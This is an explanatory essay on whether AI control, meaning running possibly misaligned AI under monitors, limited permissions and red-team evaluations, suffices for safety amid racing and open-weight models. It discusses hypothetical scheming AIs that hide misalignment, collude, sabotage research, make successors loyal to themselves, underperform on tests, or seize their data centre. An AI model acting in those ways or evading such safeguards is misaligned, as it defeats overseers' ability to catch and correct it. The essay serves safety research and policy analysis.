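# AI control as a safety strategy: does it suffice if developers race to superintelligence or open-weight models spread?

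## What is AI control, and what would it mean for it to suffice?

AI control is an approach to making advanced AI safe in which a developer runs its AI systems under safeguards meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes. The safeguards are meant to work even if the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims the developer did not want, and actively try to get round them. The older approach, alignment, means giving an AI aims that do not lead it to try to cause those outcomes. In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), Shlegeris, who heads the nonprofit Redwood Research, says people might be safe from a model either because it does not try to cause trouble or because it tries as hard as it can and is unable to. Control research tries to make models unable to cause trouble even when they try.

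AI control becomes harder to rely on as developers race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain) and as open-weight models spread. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify them.

The idea in its present form dates from December 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger published *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which tested safety measures in a simple programming setting. Redwood Research's *Reading List* describes it as the original paper on the subject. In May 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt followed it with a general argument addressed to AI companies, Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They knew that machine-learning researchers who first hear that powerful AI might seize power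 often reply that people will simply keep it under control. Those who worry about takeover had long rejected that reply, because a large number of AIs would together be very powerful, and if they were hostile they would hide it, collude and work against whatever restrained them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept this as a refutation of the casual version. They make the narrower claim that, with substantial effort but no fundamental research breakthrough, companies could build safeguards that take the hostility into account and still reduce the risk from the early generations of very useful AI.

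In the dialogue *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt explains the choice of the name "control", which hints at a need for continued vigilance. A company that believes its AIs are aligned may feel free to relax, and he feared that people inside companies would confuse control with alignment and relax when doing so was unsafe. The name does not refer to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. However, *Out of Control* (2025), which argues that alignment needs that mathematics, also cites the Redwood paper.

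### Scheming and the two lines of defence

AI control is meant to withstand a schemer, which is an AI that hides its misalignment and acts strategically to gain power later. A schemer behaves well in training and in tests because doing so gets it to a position where behaving badly would benefit it.

This makes checking hard, because an aligned AI and a patient schemer would both behave well under observation. Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote in 2024 that, without new breakthroughs, the only way they knew to confidently rule out scheming was to show that a model was too weak to do it. That method stops working as models improve. In April 2025 Shlegeris said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expected developers to reach the period of rapid, AI-driven progress still unsure whether their models were scheming, and that he would be surprised if they could get the probability below 5 per cent. He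 also doubted that such a figure would stop them from using the models.

Redwood Research therefore describes two lines of defence. Alignment is the effort to ensure that the models are not scheming. Control is the effort to ensure that, if they are scheming all the same, they cannot subvert the safety measures. A schemer can cause a catastrophe only where both efforts have failed. In symbols,

$$P(\text{catastrophe from scheming}) = P(\text{scheming}) \times P(\text{subversion succeeds} \mid \text{scheming}).$$

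Suppose that the chance of scheming is 30 per cent, a figure Shlegeris uses as an example in the podcast, and that a schemer would have a one in ten chance of beating the safeguards. The risk is then 3 per cent. Better alignment lowers the first probability and better control lowers the second. Estimating the second means assuming that the AI is scheming, so a developer can work on it, and argue about it with outsiders, without first settling whether the AI is in fact scheming. This calculation covers only harm from scheming, not accidents, misuse by people or bad advice that an AI gives honestly.

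By Redwood's standard, control "succeeds" if a scheming AI does not cause a catastrophe before someone catches it, so catching it in the act counts as a success. Shlegeris argues that a company can have a good chance of meeting this standard even if it uses an AI in a hundred places and an attack in each would have a 10 per cent chance of working, which makes disaster look almost certain. If the company catches the other 90 per cent of attacks, the first attack either succeeds or exposes the AI, so the company has a 90 per cent chance of catching the AI before any attack succeeds. This holds only if catching the AI changes what the company does next, and Shlegeris is not sure that it would at a company under enough pressure to carry on.

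### A company with spies in it

Redwood borrows its way of thinking from computer security. Companies that take security seriously assume that some of their employees are compromised, because they cannot make sure that none are. They try to ensure that certain security properties hold even so, such as that model weights (the parameters learned in training, which are all a thief needs to run the model) never leave the company's servers. Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, told an audience of security specialists that "there are no spies inside Google" would be a terrible thing for Google to rely on. Asking job candidates whether they are spies would not help, because the spies would lie. One of his examples of what an insider can do was a researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who had apparently sabotaged several competing projects there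 and then attended the meetings held to work out what was wrong.

AIs are in some respects harder to guard against than spies. Probably fewer than one in a hundred Google employees is a spy, so requiring a second employee's approval offers some protection. Copies of one model are likely to be all scheming or all honest, so asking one copy to vouch for another may add very little. AIs may also develop abilities that no human spy has. But a developer controls everything an AI sees and can record everything it does, whereas spies go home in the evening and meet their handlers. The developer can also test the same model with thousands of staged temptations, which no human employee would tolerate. The comparison gives good reason to assume that insiders are hostile, but much less reason to think that the defence will work as well against AIs as it does against people.

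The insiders Redwood has in mind are AIs deployed internally, meaning that a developer uses its own models inside the company, including models it has not yet released. Shlegeris imagines a company running perhaps 100,000 copies of its newest model, each about 15 times as fast as a human, which together do nearly all the work its researchers used to do. These AIs would write code, run experiments and handle the weights of dangerous models, access that a company gives people only after vetting them. He worries more about AIs quietly taking over the data centre they already run in than about them escaping onto the internet. An escaped AI would start with no money and have to find hardware, while the data centre has enough to run all 100,000 copies.

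AIs could also cause harm more slowly. Those that do research could deliberately do it badly or, as Greenblatt told Filan, do it so that the next AI is loyal to the current one instead of to humanity. Shlegeris and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours call this the chronic problem, and a break-in the acute one. Redwood has found the chronic problem more confusing to study, partly because no single act in a long run of slightly poor work would give the AI away.

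The measures themselves fall into a few families.

- **Monitoring:** automated systems, often weaker AIs that the developer has more reason to trust, watch what the AI does and flag what looks suspicious.
- **Limited permissions:** the developer withholds access and information that could make a catastrophe easier, while trying to lose as little useful work as possible.
- **Human review:** people examine the small share of actions that look most dangerous, since they cannot examine them all.
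- **Security:** the developer hardens its computers and networks against an attacker who is already inside.

AI control sounds somewhat like what an earlier generation of safety researchers called "boxing" an AI. Greenblatt distinguishes the two by saying that a box only restricts. People who spoke of boxing also tended to picture an immensely powerful system that was allowed to do almost nothing, whereas he uses "control" for AIs of roughly human ability that have fairly broad freedom to work under observation.

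Redwood proposes testing whether safety measures are good enough with a control evaluation. A red team, assigned to attack the safeguards, searches for the best strategies a hostile model could follow and trains the model to carry them out. Redwood considers this much more tractable than testing for alignment, because it measures what the model can do rather than its motives. In the founding essay on AI control, Shlegeris and Greenblatt estimate that if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1 per cent, the true chance would be more like 5 to 20 per cent, because the evaluation itself might be faulty. Their estimate is a rough judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a model could pass and still pose a serious risk.

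### What its authors disclaim

Nobody at Redwood presents control as a way to contain a superintelligence. The 2024 essay states that control will not work for arbitrarily powerful AIs, because the humans and weaker AIs that do the checking eventually fall too far behind the AI they check. Control is meant for what the essay calls transformatively useful AI, which means systems that can substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. According to the essay, safety for anything wildly superintelligent will probably have to rest on alignment, or on some other method that does more than limit what the AI can get away with.

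Commenting on researcher John Wentworth's critique *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". He called it a tractable way of making the situation safer, and did not accept that its limits are a reason to give it less than, say, a fifth of all research effort on AI safety.

### Three meanings of "suffice"

An argument over whether control suffices can easily run at cross purposes, because at least three different things might be meant.

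In the most modest sense, *safe operation*, control suffices if the controlled AIs themselves cause no catastrophe while people are using them. Control evaluations are meant to estimate this, and most of Redwood's early technical work, which concentrated on break-ins and other sudden disasters, is relevant to it.

*Safe successors* is a stricter standard, under which the work that people get out of controlled AIs must make later, stronger AIs safe. Wentworth describes this as the big hope behind the whole agenda, that AI of around human level can solve the technical problems of superintelligence. In the dialogue on control as a framing, Greenblatt accepts his partner's summary that safe operation alone is not yet an "existential success story". People would have useful AIs and be richer, but the AIs would then improve until the safeguards failed. Slow sabotage also matters a great deal under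 this standard, because research that an AI has deliberately spoiled may do no harm until somebody relies on it.

*A safe world* is the most demanding standard. Control meets it only if humanity stays safe even when other developers and users apply no control. Control safeguards protect against the AIs they are applied to, but do nothing directly about a careless rival's AI or an open-weight model on a stranger's machine. In April 2025 Shlegeris described the likely situation as a bunch of companies within three months of each other, with open source somewhere in the middle of the pack, and called it very scary. Even a method that fully succeeded in making stronger AI safe would help only where people chose to use it. Controlled AIs might help others indirectly. Greenblatt mentions having them build tools that make control cheap and easy for other developers, but those developers would still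 have to adopt the tools.

In all three senses, control suffices only if it leaves nothing essential undone. Shlegeris usually makes the much weaker claim that control contributes meaningfully. He calls it "pretty good" if control cuts the chance that an AI takes over its data centre from 30 per cent to 15, though nobody would call a 15 per cent chance sufficient safety. In a 2025 talk, he guessed that a developer that tried really hard could cut the risk from deploying scheming models twentyfold, but he did not expect companies to try that hard. He had once hoped that control could support formal arguments that a given deployment carried very little risk from scheming. In April 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that this seemed so implausible he had stopped thinking about it, and he was looking for cheap measures that a hurried company might adopt.

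Control contributes only if the world is better off with it than without it, once side effects are counted. Several people who replied to Shlegeris under Wentworth's article made this point. Safeguards that let a company get useful research out of AIs it does not trust will also let it get research on building stronger AIs, perhaps faster than research on making them safe. If that effect were large enough, control could make the AIs completely safe to operate and still leave the world worse off.

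## How is controlled AI supposed to lower the risk from later, stronger AI?

The plan concerns the period just before superintelligence, which safety researchers used to pass over. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that it was reasonable to think mainly about superintelligence when powerful AI might have been ten or fifty years away. The period just before it mattered more once it seemed that dangerous AI might arrive within two to seven years. AIs in this period could cause a catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures, but countermeasures have some hope of working.

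Redwood wants developers to stay as long as they can at the stage where AI is very useful and dangerous but still controllable, and to spend that time preparing for superintelligence. A developer would run many copies of such an AI under safeguards and have them work on the safety of later AIs. It would then apply the results, or share them with others, before anyone built an AI that no safeguards could control.

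### What the AIs would work on

Redwood Research borrows most of its list of tasks from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky imagined a leading AI company, called Magma, and an international agency that might set rules for it and its rivals. Magma could use its current AIs to align stronger ones and to develop better alignment methods, which it would then publish. The agency could require every developer's systems to do as well in alignment tests as they would if built with the best known method. AIs could also find and patch security holes, search Magma's data for traces of hostile AIs at work elsewhere, and help the agency check that nobody is breaking an agreement, such as a promise not to build systems above a certain capability without passing safety tests. Karnofsky also wanted AIs to advise both organisations on where the next big dangers lay.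 Redwood adds the task of evaluating risk in a way outsiders can follow, because governments and rival companies are more likely to slow down for a danger they have seen demonstrated.

Karnofsky was writing about aligned AIs. Redwood keeps his list but changes "aligned" to "safe" in most places, so the AIs that do the work may be hostile. This is easier to accept when people can test the work. Engineers can test a security patch, sceptics can repeat a demonstration of dangerous behaviour, and outside experts can attack a proposed method of tracking chips. Nobody can test strategic advice in the same way before acting on it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt doubts that methods based mostly on control would work if AIs were setting the overall strategy for handling AI risk. Alignment research is harder to test than a security patch but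 easier than strategic advice, and whether hostile AIs would do it well is one of the main disputes about control.

A developer must also choose to spend its AI labour on safety. Google, too, plans to use AI to help align AI, and *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that this plan works only if a future Google can be trusted to devote enough of its computing power to alignment research.

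### Useful and dangerous before uncontrollable

The plan needs AI to become useful enough before it becomes impossible to control. In the 2024 essay, Shlegeris and Greenblatt define three properties that an AI might have:

- *Very dangerous*: it could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
- *Transformatively useful*: it could make later AIs substantially safer, probably by speeding up research and some other work by a large factor, perhaps 30.
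- *Uncontrollable*: it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of those safeguards, that controlling it is infeasible.

They expect developers to build AIs with the first two properties before they build any with the third.

They think a transformatively useful AI will probably be very dangerous because being useful and being dangerous take the same skills. To do the work on Karnofsky's list, an AI needs broad knowledge, an understanding of its own situation, and the ability to make complicated plans, write software, reason about research and communicate well. An AI with all of these could probably also survive on its own, spread and gather power. This part of the argument is fairly convincing, and it explains why a developer cannot simply wait for an AI that is useful and harmless.

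The harder claim is that an AI can be transformatively useful and still controllable. Redwood worries most about AIs that are "qualitatively wildly superhuman" at something, meaning they do things a team of people could not do, or could not understand, even with months of work and good tools. The classic example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which human experts had not expected. That level of skill is harmless in Go, but in hacking, persuasion or the manipulation of scientific results it would probably defeat both the safeguards and the tests of them.

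Redwood argues that the first transformatively useful AI will not be wildly superhuman at everything, because some weaker AI would already have been transformatively useful. That follows if capability rises in small steps, but if one model is far better than the last, a developer could skip the range in which models are both useful and controllable.

Redwood thinks an AI is unlikely to be wildly superhuman at hacking alone, for two reasons. None of the tasks on Karnofsky's list needs such an extreme ability, so nobody has to train for it. Hacking skill should also rise roughly in step with general ability, as long as developers do not train much harder on hacking than on the work they want. Redwood's evidence is that the strengths and weaknesses of language models were not wildly different from people's, though it admits that this rested on only a few data points. But finding security holes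 is one of the tasks on the list, so a company that followed the plan would have a reason to train the skill that threatens its safeguards. It might well go further than the plan requires if customers wanted more.

The researchers admit that their optimism about AIs without any wildly superhuman skill is harder to justify. Every safeguard they had considered fails under some conditions. They became hopeful after working through many cases from the AI's point of view and finding that it was usually in a bad position. It cannot easily tell a real opportunity to misbehave from a staged one, it gets no practice at beating the safeguards, and it may not know what the developer has changed since it last ran. This is expert judgement, which is weaker support than an experiment would be. Their optimism also depends on the developer having a reasonably capable weaker model that it can trust. In 2024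 they were confident that GPT-4 was not scheming, and they said they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly colluding.

In a 2026 essay, Greenblatt also raises the possibility, which he considers unlikely, that AIs take over before they can do all the work of safety research. Taking over may not require some of the skills that the research does, such as good judgement on confusing conceptual questions. This does not contradict the 2024 claim, since an AI can speed up research thirtyfold without being able to do all of it. But it means that the range in which AIs are both useful and controllable might end before they can do the research without people.

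### How long the work would take

Even if the order is right, developers need enough time in the useful and controllable range. Redwood's estimate of how long the work would take amounts to a short formula:

$$T = s + \frac{W}{a}$$

Here $T$ is the total time needed, $s$ is the time people take to set up safeguards and other safety measures, $W$ is the number of years the research would take at the old pace, and $a$ is the factor by which AI speeds it up. Redwood's illustrative figures are $s$ = 3 months, $W$ = 30 years and $a$ = 30. Thirty years of research then takes one year, and $T$ is 15 months.

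With an AI that speeds up research 3,000-fold, the same thirty years would take less than four days, but the three months of set-up would remain. Making the AI a hundred times faster cuts the total only from 15 months to a little over three. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that a job can't take less time than the parts that aren't sped up. Redwood concludes that a much more powerful AI saves only a limited amount of time and may be far more dangerous.

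The table gives $T$ in months for other values of $W$ and $a$, always with three months of set-up.

| Research needed at the old pace ($W$) | $a$ = 3 | $a$ = 10 | $a$ = 30 | $a$ = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 43 | 15 | 7 | about 3 |
| 30 years | 123 | 39 | 15 | about 3 |
| 100 years | 403 | 123 | 43 | about 3.5 |

Except in the last column, the results depend almost entirely on the ratio of $W$ to $a$, and neither number is well known. Doubling the research needed, or halving the speed-up, lengthens Redwood's 15 months to 27. If AI made the research only three times as fast, the work would take more than ten years.

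Redwood defines $W$ as the research needed to make all earlier human work obsolete. The research needed to make a superintelligence safe is a different amount, which could be more than thirty years' worth or less. The speed-up also has to apply to the whole research process, including the experiments that researchers wait for and the results that people have to understand before they rely on them. If just 5 per cent of the thirty years, or 18 months, is human work that AI cannot speed up, and the rest goes 30 times as fast, the total is about 29 months. Even speeding up the rest 3,000-fold would reduce the total only to about 18 months.

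The set-up time is easier to change, since whatever a company finishes before the useful AI arrives comes off the three months.

### How long a developer would have

The plan depends on how long the leading developers stay ahead. In 2024 Redwood thought it likely that, by default, one to three years would pass between a few leading developers having transformatively useful AI and other developers posing a large risk. That might be enough time if the leaders kept their AIs controlled throughout. Redwood's 15 months would fit into three years but overrun one year by three months. With a three-month set-up, AIs working 30 times as fast would complete 22.5 of the 30 years of research by the end of a one-year lead and 7.5 by the end of a six-month lead. A three-month lead would leave no time for the research.

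The premise also requires every leading developer to show restraint. If three companies reach transformatively useful AI at about the same time and one continues at full speed, it may build an uncontrollable AI long before anyone outside the group catches up. Redwood thought the gap between the first useful, controllable AI and the first uncontrollable one could easily be as short as six months or a year if developers moved as fast as possible. It hoped they would choose to extend the gap to several years.

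Controlled AIs might help delay the development of stronger AI. They could produce clearer evidence of risk, help governments enforce their policies, and design restrictions that companies and states would find easier to accept, including better ways to track the chips used to train AI. But better tracking would help little if governments did not want a slowdown, and evidence of danger might reach them too late to act on. Redwood thinks political support is only somewhat harder to turn into delay than into money or computing power.

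A developer may also keep going when it would prefer to stop. Shlegeris gives several reasons why a company might deploy AIs that it suspects of scheming: its competitors may be more careless and have no plans to slow down, countries may have failed to reach an agreement, or hostile AIs may already have escaped and be operating elsewhere. In such cases, the time that controlled AIs have for safety research would depend on actors outside the company.

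### What comes after the control period

Control eventually fails as AIs improve, so developers need a way to stop relying on it. Redwood usually proposes a *handoff*, the point at which people let AIs manage the development and safety of later AIs. In a full handoff, as Greenblatt describes it, AIs do virtually all the work of building better and more aligned successors, deal with outside risks and make the strategic decisions. People would keep longer-term choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth. If the AIs turned out to be hostile at that point, control would no longer protect people. A developer could also hand over some tasks earlier while keeping others under control.

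The AIs that take over this work must not be schemers, and they must do it honestly and competently even when nobody can check it. Greenblatt hopes that they need not be perfect, because AIs that are sufficiently aligned and wise would make their successors more so. He calls this starting point the "Basin of Good Deference", and he is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. With a good start, he guesses that the AIs would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about one month. He puts a question mark after the figure, which doesn't include the chance of getting a good start. If that chance were 50 per cent, his figure would imply a little over a 45 per cent chance of success by that route. His essay also mostly assumes that scheming has already been ruled out, which he considers a large part of the difficulty.

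Greenblatt would hand the job over to AIs only slightly more capable than it requires, roughly at the level of top human experts, because smarter AIs are more likely to be schemers and are harder to oversee. He argues that waiting for faster AIs would gain little, because if people need several months to make the handoff safe, it hardly matters whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times as fast. He expects companies to be tempted to keep building stronger models and put off preparing for a handoff, because handing over sounds scarier.

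He also worries that AIs fit for a handoff may already be far beyond people in some respects. Suppose the job requires an AI to learn from a few examples as well as a human expert does. An AI that learned that efficiently and trained on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime might quickly become very superhuman. Control could then fail before anyone had an AI fit to take over.

A *long pause* would give people much more time. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Redwood's thirty years of research would then have to go only about three times faster to fit into the ten years available. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the delay would give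 society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the economy could still double every year during the slowdown. Developers would therefore still be running powerful AIs, and for as long as they could not be sure of the AIs' motives, they would need control for years instead of months.

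The pause depends on governments knowing where the chips are. Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would allow chip sales only to licensed customers, send inspectors, and trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' enormous power use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Finding the chips would be of little use, however, if either government stopped wanting the deal. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent in the scenario with the most political will to 75 per cent in the one with almost no dedicated effort.

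A pause may only postpone the handoff to AIs. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers said that people should mostly be handing over to AIs by the end of the slowdown. He agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough for this might be very difficult.

People could instead try to keep up with AI by changing themselves. *Whole-brain emulation* would run a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, where it could think much faster than the original. Controlled AIs could do much of the research needed to build one. Emulated people could then make the decisions that humans can't check and that a handoff would leave to AIs. Improving living brains, the other form of human augmentation, has the same aim but would leave people thinking at biological speed. Both seem to require a long pause to be in place already, since nobody has emulated a human brain and a company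 with a lead of a few months would have little hope of being the first to do so. Greenblatt mentions emulated minds and a pause of several decades as other acceptable outcomes, but expects both to be harder to reach than a handoff.

The leading developer could also *let itself be overtaken*. It would stop making its models more capable, put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whichever company passed it. This needs no treaty or new technology, and giving up so valuable a lead might persuade governments that the danger is real. The developer could take as long as it liked over its research, but anything it finished after a rival had built an uncontrollable AI might come too late. It would also have no control over how others used its methods, and a rival in a hurry might ignore them if they were expensive or slow. Few chief executives would volunteer for this, and a company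 that expected its rivals to ignore its safety work could use that to justify staying ahead.

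## Up to what level of capability can control hold?

Each of these options depends on how capable an AI can be before control fails. A developer that can control only AIs too weak to do the research gains little by staying at that stage. One that can control much stronger AIs gets more useful help from them and can wait longer before it must trust them. Redwood claims that control has a limit but does not claim to know where it is.

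Control is limited by the abilities of the people and trusted weaker AIs that a developer uses to check its strongest AI. Their abilities are more or less fixed at any given time, while the AI they check keeps improving. If the gap is small, a reviewer can read the AI's code and see what it does. As the gap grows, the reviewer needs longer for each piece of work and understands less of it. Redwood Research expects that safeguards will eventually either stop working or cost so much that the AI is no longer worth using. The control ceiling is the highest capability at which control still works at an affordable cost.

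Control could become too expensive before it reaches any other limit. Suppose one team can check everything an AI produces. If the next AI produces thirty times as much, and each piece takes twice as long to understand, the developer needs sixty teams to check everything. The developer could instead check only a sample and risk letting harmful work through. It could also slow the AI down to the speed of its reviewers, but then it would lose much of the reason for using the AI.

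Control depends more on the capability gap between the untrusted model and its trusted checker than on the absolute level of capability, so its upper limit isn't fixed. In 2024, Redwood had GPT-4 in mind as the trusted checker. If alignment researchers could show that a much stronger model was not scheming, that model could do the checking, and control would hold at higher levels of capability.

Whether control holds also depends on which skills the AI is ahead in. Superhuman play at Go is harmless because no safeguard depends on Go, but other superhuman skills threaten things that safeguards do depend on. Superhuman hacking threatens the computers that enforce limits, superhuman persuasion threatens the people who make judgements, and a superhuman ability to distort research results threatens the evidence about how dangerous the AI is.

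A developer would sometimes know that it did not understand what its AI had made. Redwood's example is a new protein that the AI designed by a method nobody could follow, even after months of study. Refusing to use such work might mean giving up much of the AI's value. A worse case would be work that looked ordinary but had an effect no reviewer foresaw.

Control would weaken before it failed completely, because work that is quite hard to understand, though not impossible, is already much harder to check. This fits Shlegeris's view that control can still help with moderately superintelligent systems.

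People who want less work on control often argue that control will be hard when it matters most. The LessWrong forum article *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* recommends about eight times as much effort on alignment as on control. One commenter agreed that control should take "a big haircut" for this reason, but called it only one consideration among several. The commenter also expected the problem to be smaller for control methods that look inside the model.

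### How far to trust a good test result

A developer cannot find the highest capability level at which control holds just by testing stronger AIs until one fails, because the tests themselves become unreliable when AIs are capable enough. A control evaluation is reliable only if the red team is at least as good as the AI at finding attacks, and if the developer can measure what the AI can do even when it underperforms on purpose. Redwood expects the red team to have the advantage at first, because its members can take their time, use AI assistants and try again when an attack fails, but a sufficiently capable AI could still outdo them.

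Redwood's margin of error, under which a measured risk below 1 per cent probably means a true risk of 5 to 20 per cent, is wide even for the early systems that control is meant for. A simple formula shows how such a gap can arise:

$$R = (1-e)\,m + e\,h$$

Here $R$ is the true risk if the AI is scheming, $m$ is the risk the evaluation measured, $e$ is the chance that the evaluation missed something important, and $h$ is the chance of catastrophe if it did. In the worst case, anything the evaluation missed leads to catastrophe, so $h$ is 1. With a measured risk of 1 per cent, Redwood's range then corresponds to a chance of about 4 to 19 per cent that the evaluation missed something.

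A better score would hardly lower the true risk. If the chance of a serious oversight is 10 per cent, cutting the measured risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the true risk only from 10.9 to 10.1 per cent. To lower it much further, the developer would need a better evaluation or a second line of defence that does not fail for the same reasons. With the 30 per cent chance of scheming from the earlier example, Redwood's range gives an overall risk of 1.5 to 6 per cent, compared with less than 0.3 per cent based on the test result alone.

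### The ceiling and the handoff

The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* compares the control ceiling with the capability an AI would need for a handoff. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote it mainly for a responsible company one to twelve months ahead of its rivals, and they call it a very rough draft. In the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers explains that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than the scenario, in which people spend many years working with roughly human-level AIs.

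The roadmap defines three levels of capability:

- *Initial transformative AI* speeds up the labour of AI research more than threefold, or can do virtually all of the work that a fairly senior research engineer at the company did in early 2025.
- *Min-H*, the minimum for handoff, is the general capability an AI would need to manage the development and safety of later AIs, assuming that it was also aligned and that the developer had trained any narrow skills it lacked.
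- *Max-C* is the control ceiling.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect scheming to become a serious concern at around the first level. By Min-H, an AI could automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. Nobody knows how much faster research would go by then, and Larsen's 80 per cent confidence range is 5 to 100 times.

AI would probably speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety results are harder to check. One estimate in the roadmap is that speeding up AI research by a factor of $x$ speeds up safety research by $x^{0.6}$. A threefold speed-up in AI research would make safety research about 1.9 times as fast, and a fifteenfold speed-up about five times as fast. If the rule held at higher levels, the thirtyfold speed-up in safety research in Redwood's earlier time estimate would require AI research to go about 290 times as fast. That is well beyond Larsen's range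 for Min-H, and Greenblatt expects safety research to fall even further behind at high levels.

The roadmap advises the company to keep its AIs under control until they reach Min-H, then stop making them more capable. The company would spend most of its remaining lead making them trustworthy before handing over to them. Stopping later would make the AIs more useful during the pause, but going beyond Min-H would probably add little, because people would still have to understand the research before they could rely on it. The advice assumes that control still works at Min-H. Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be higher than Min-H, but they are unsure.

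### If control fails before a handoff is possible

If Max-C is below Min-H, the company will lose the ability to control its AIs before they are capable enough to take over the research from people. It could stop at Max-C and do the remaining research with weaker AIs. This is a good option if the company has years to spare, but if it leads by only a few months, a rival would probably overtake it before the research was finished.

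The company could instead keep going and hope that the AIs between the two levels were not scheming. In that range, control would no longer protect it against an alignment failure. Greenblatt and Larsen lean towards accepting some of this risk when the lead is short, because doing so leaves more time to make the handoff safe. They also discuss giving up control early, to save effort for the handoff, if scheming seems unlikely or the situation is desperate.

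The company could also try to close the gap. Better safeguards would raise Max-C, and training AIs in the skills a handoff needs would lower Min-H. Those skills include good judgement on conceptual questions whose answers are hard for people to check. But this training is also capability research, which might bring more dangerous AIs sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to pass both levels without a deliberate handoff.

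There is some reason to fear that control will fail before AIs are ready for a handoff. Developers can train AIs most easily on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, but a handoff also requires sound judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check. An AI might therefore become extremely good at hacking before it could be relied on to judge a safety plan. Results from TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark that tests judgement about AI safety research, are weak evidence of this. According to Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, scores have been falling over time once a shortcut is removed, and OpenAI's models have fallen below chance. He adds that the models may just disagree with the people who made the test about what good research is.

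### Where today's systems stand

The best-known measure of AI capability has reached the limit of what it can reliably measure. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimate doesn't show whether the model is just above that level or far beyond it.

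In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the rise does not show that Claude could run the research without people.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power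 was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that estimate is very uncertain.

This does not mean that Anthropic is two thirds of the way to the roadmap's threefold threshold. METR estimated how much faster the models improve, while the threshold concerns how much faster the research labour goes. Faster labour has a smaller effect on the models, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to compare the two, with a best guess that labour going four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. A simple curve that fits this estimate is

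$$P \approx L^{0.4}$$

where $P$ is the speed-up in progress and $L$ the speed-up in labour. On this curve, threefold labour corresponds to progress about 1.55 times as fast. The table applies the curve to several estimates of Anthropic's pace, and assumes in each case that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Compared with the earlier pace | Speed-up due to AI | Implied speed-up of labour |
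|---|---|---|---|
| METR's low end | 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| METR's central estimate | 2 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| METR's high end | 3 | 2.6 | 11 |

METR's central estimate would put Anthropic past the roadmap's first threshold, but the lower estimates would not. The conversion rests on a single guess by Redwood, so the result is uncertain. Still, initial transformative AI may already exist inside one company. In April 2026 Redwood guessed that labour was going only about 1.55 times as fast, which on the same curve means progress about 1.2 times as fast. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, one of the roadmap's authors, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress has been much faster than that.

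Some estimates are higher still, though the evidence behind them is weaker. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, and assuming the code was of equal quality, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree with him.

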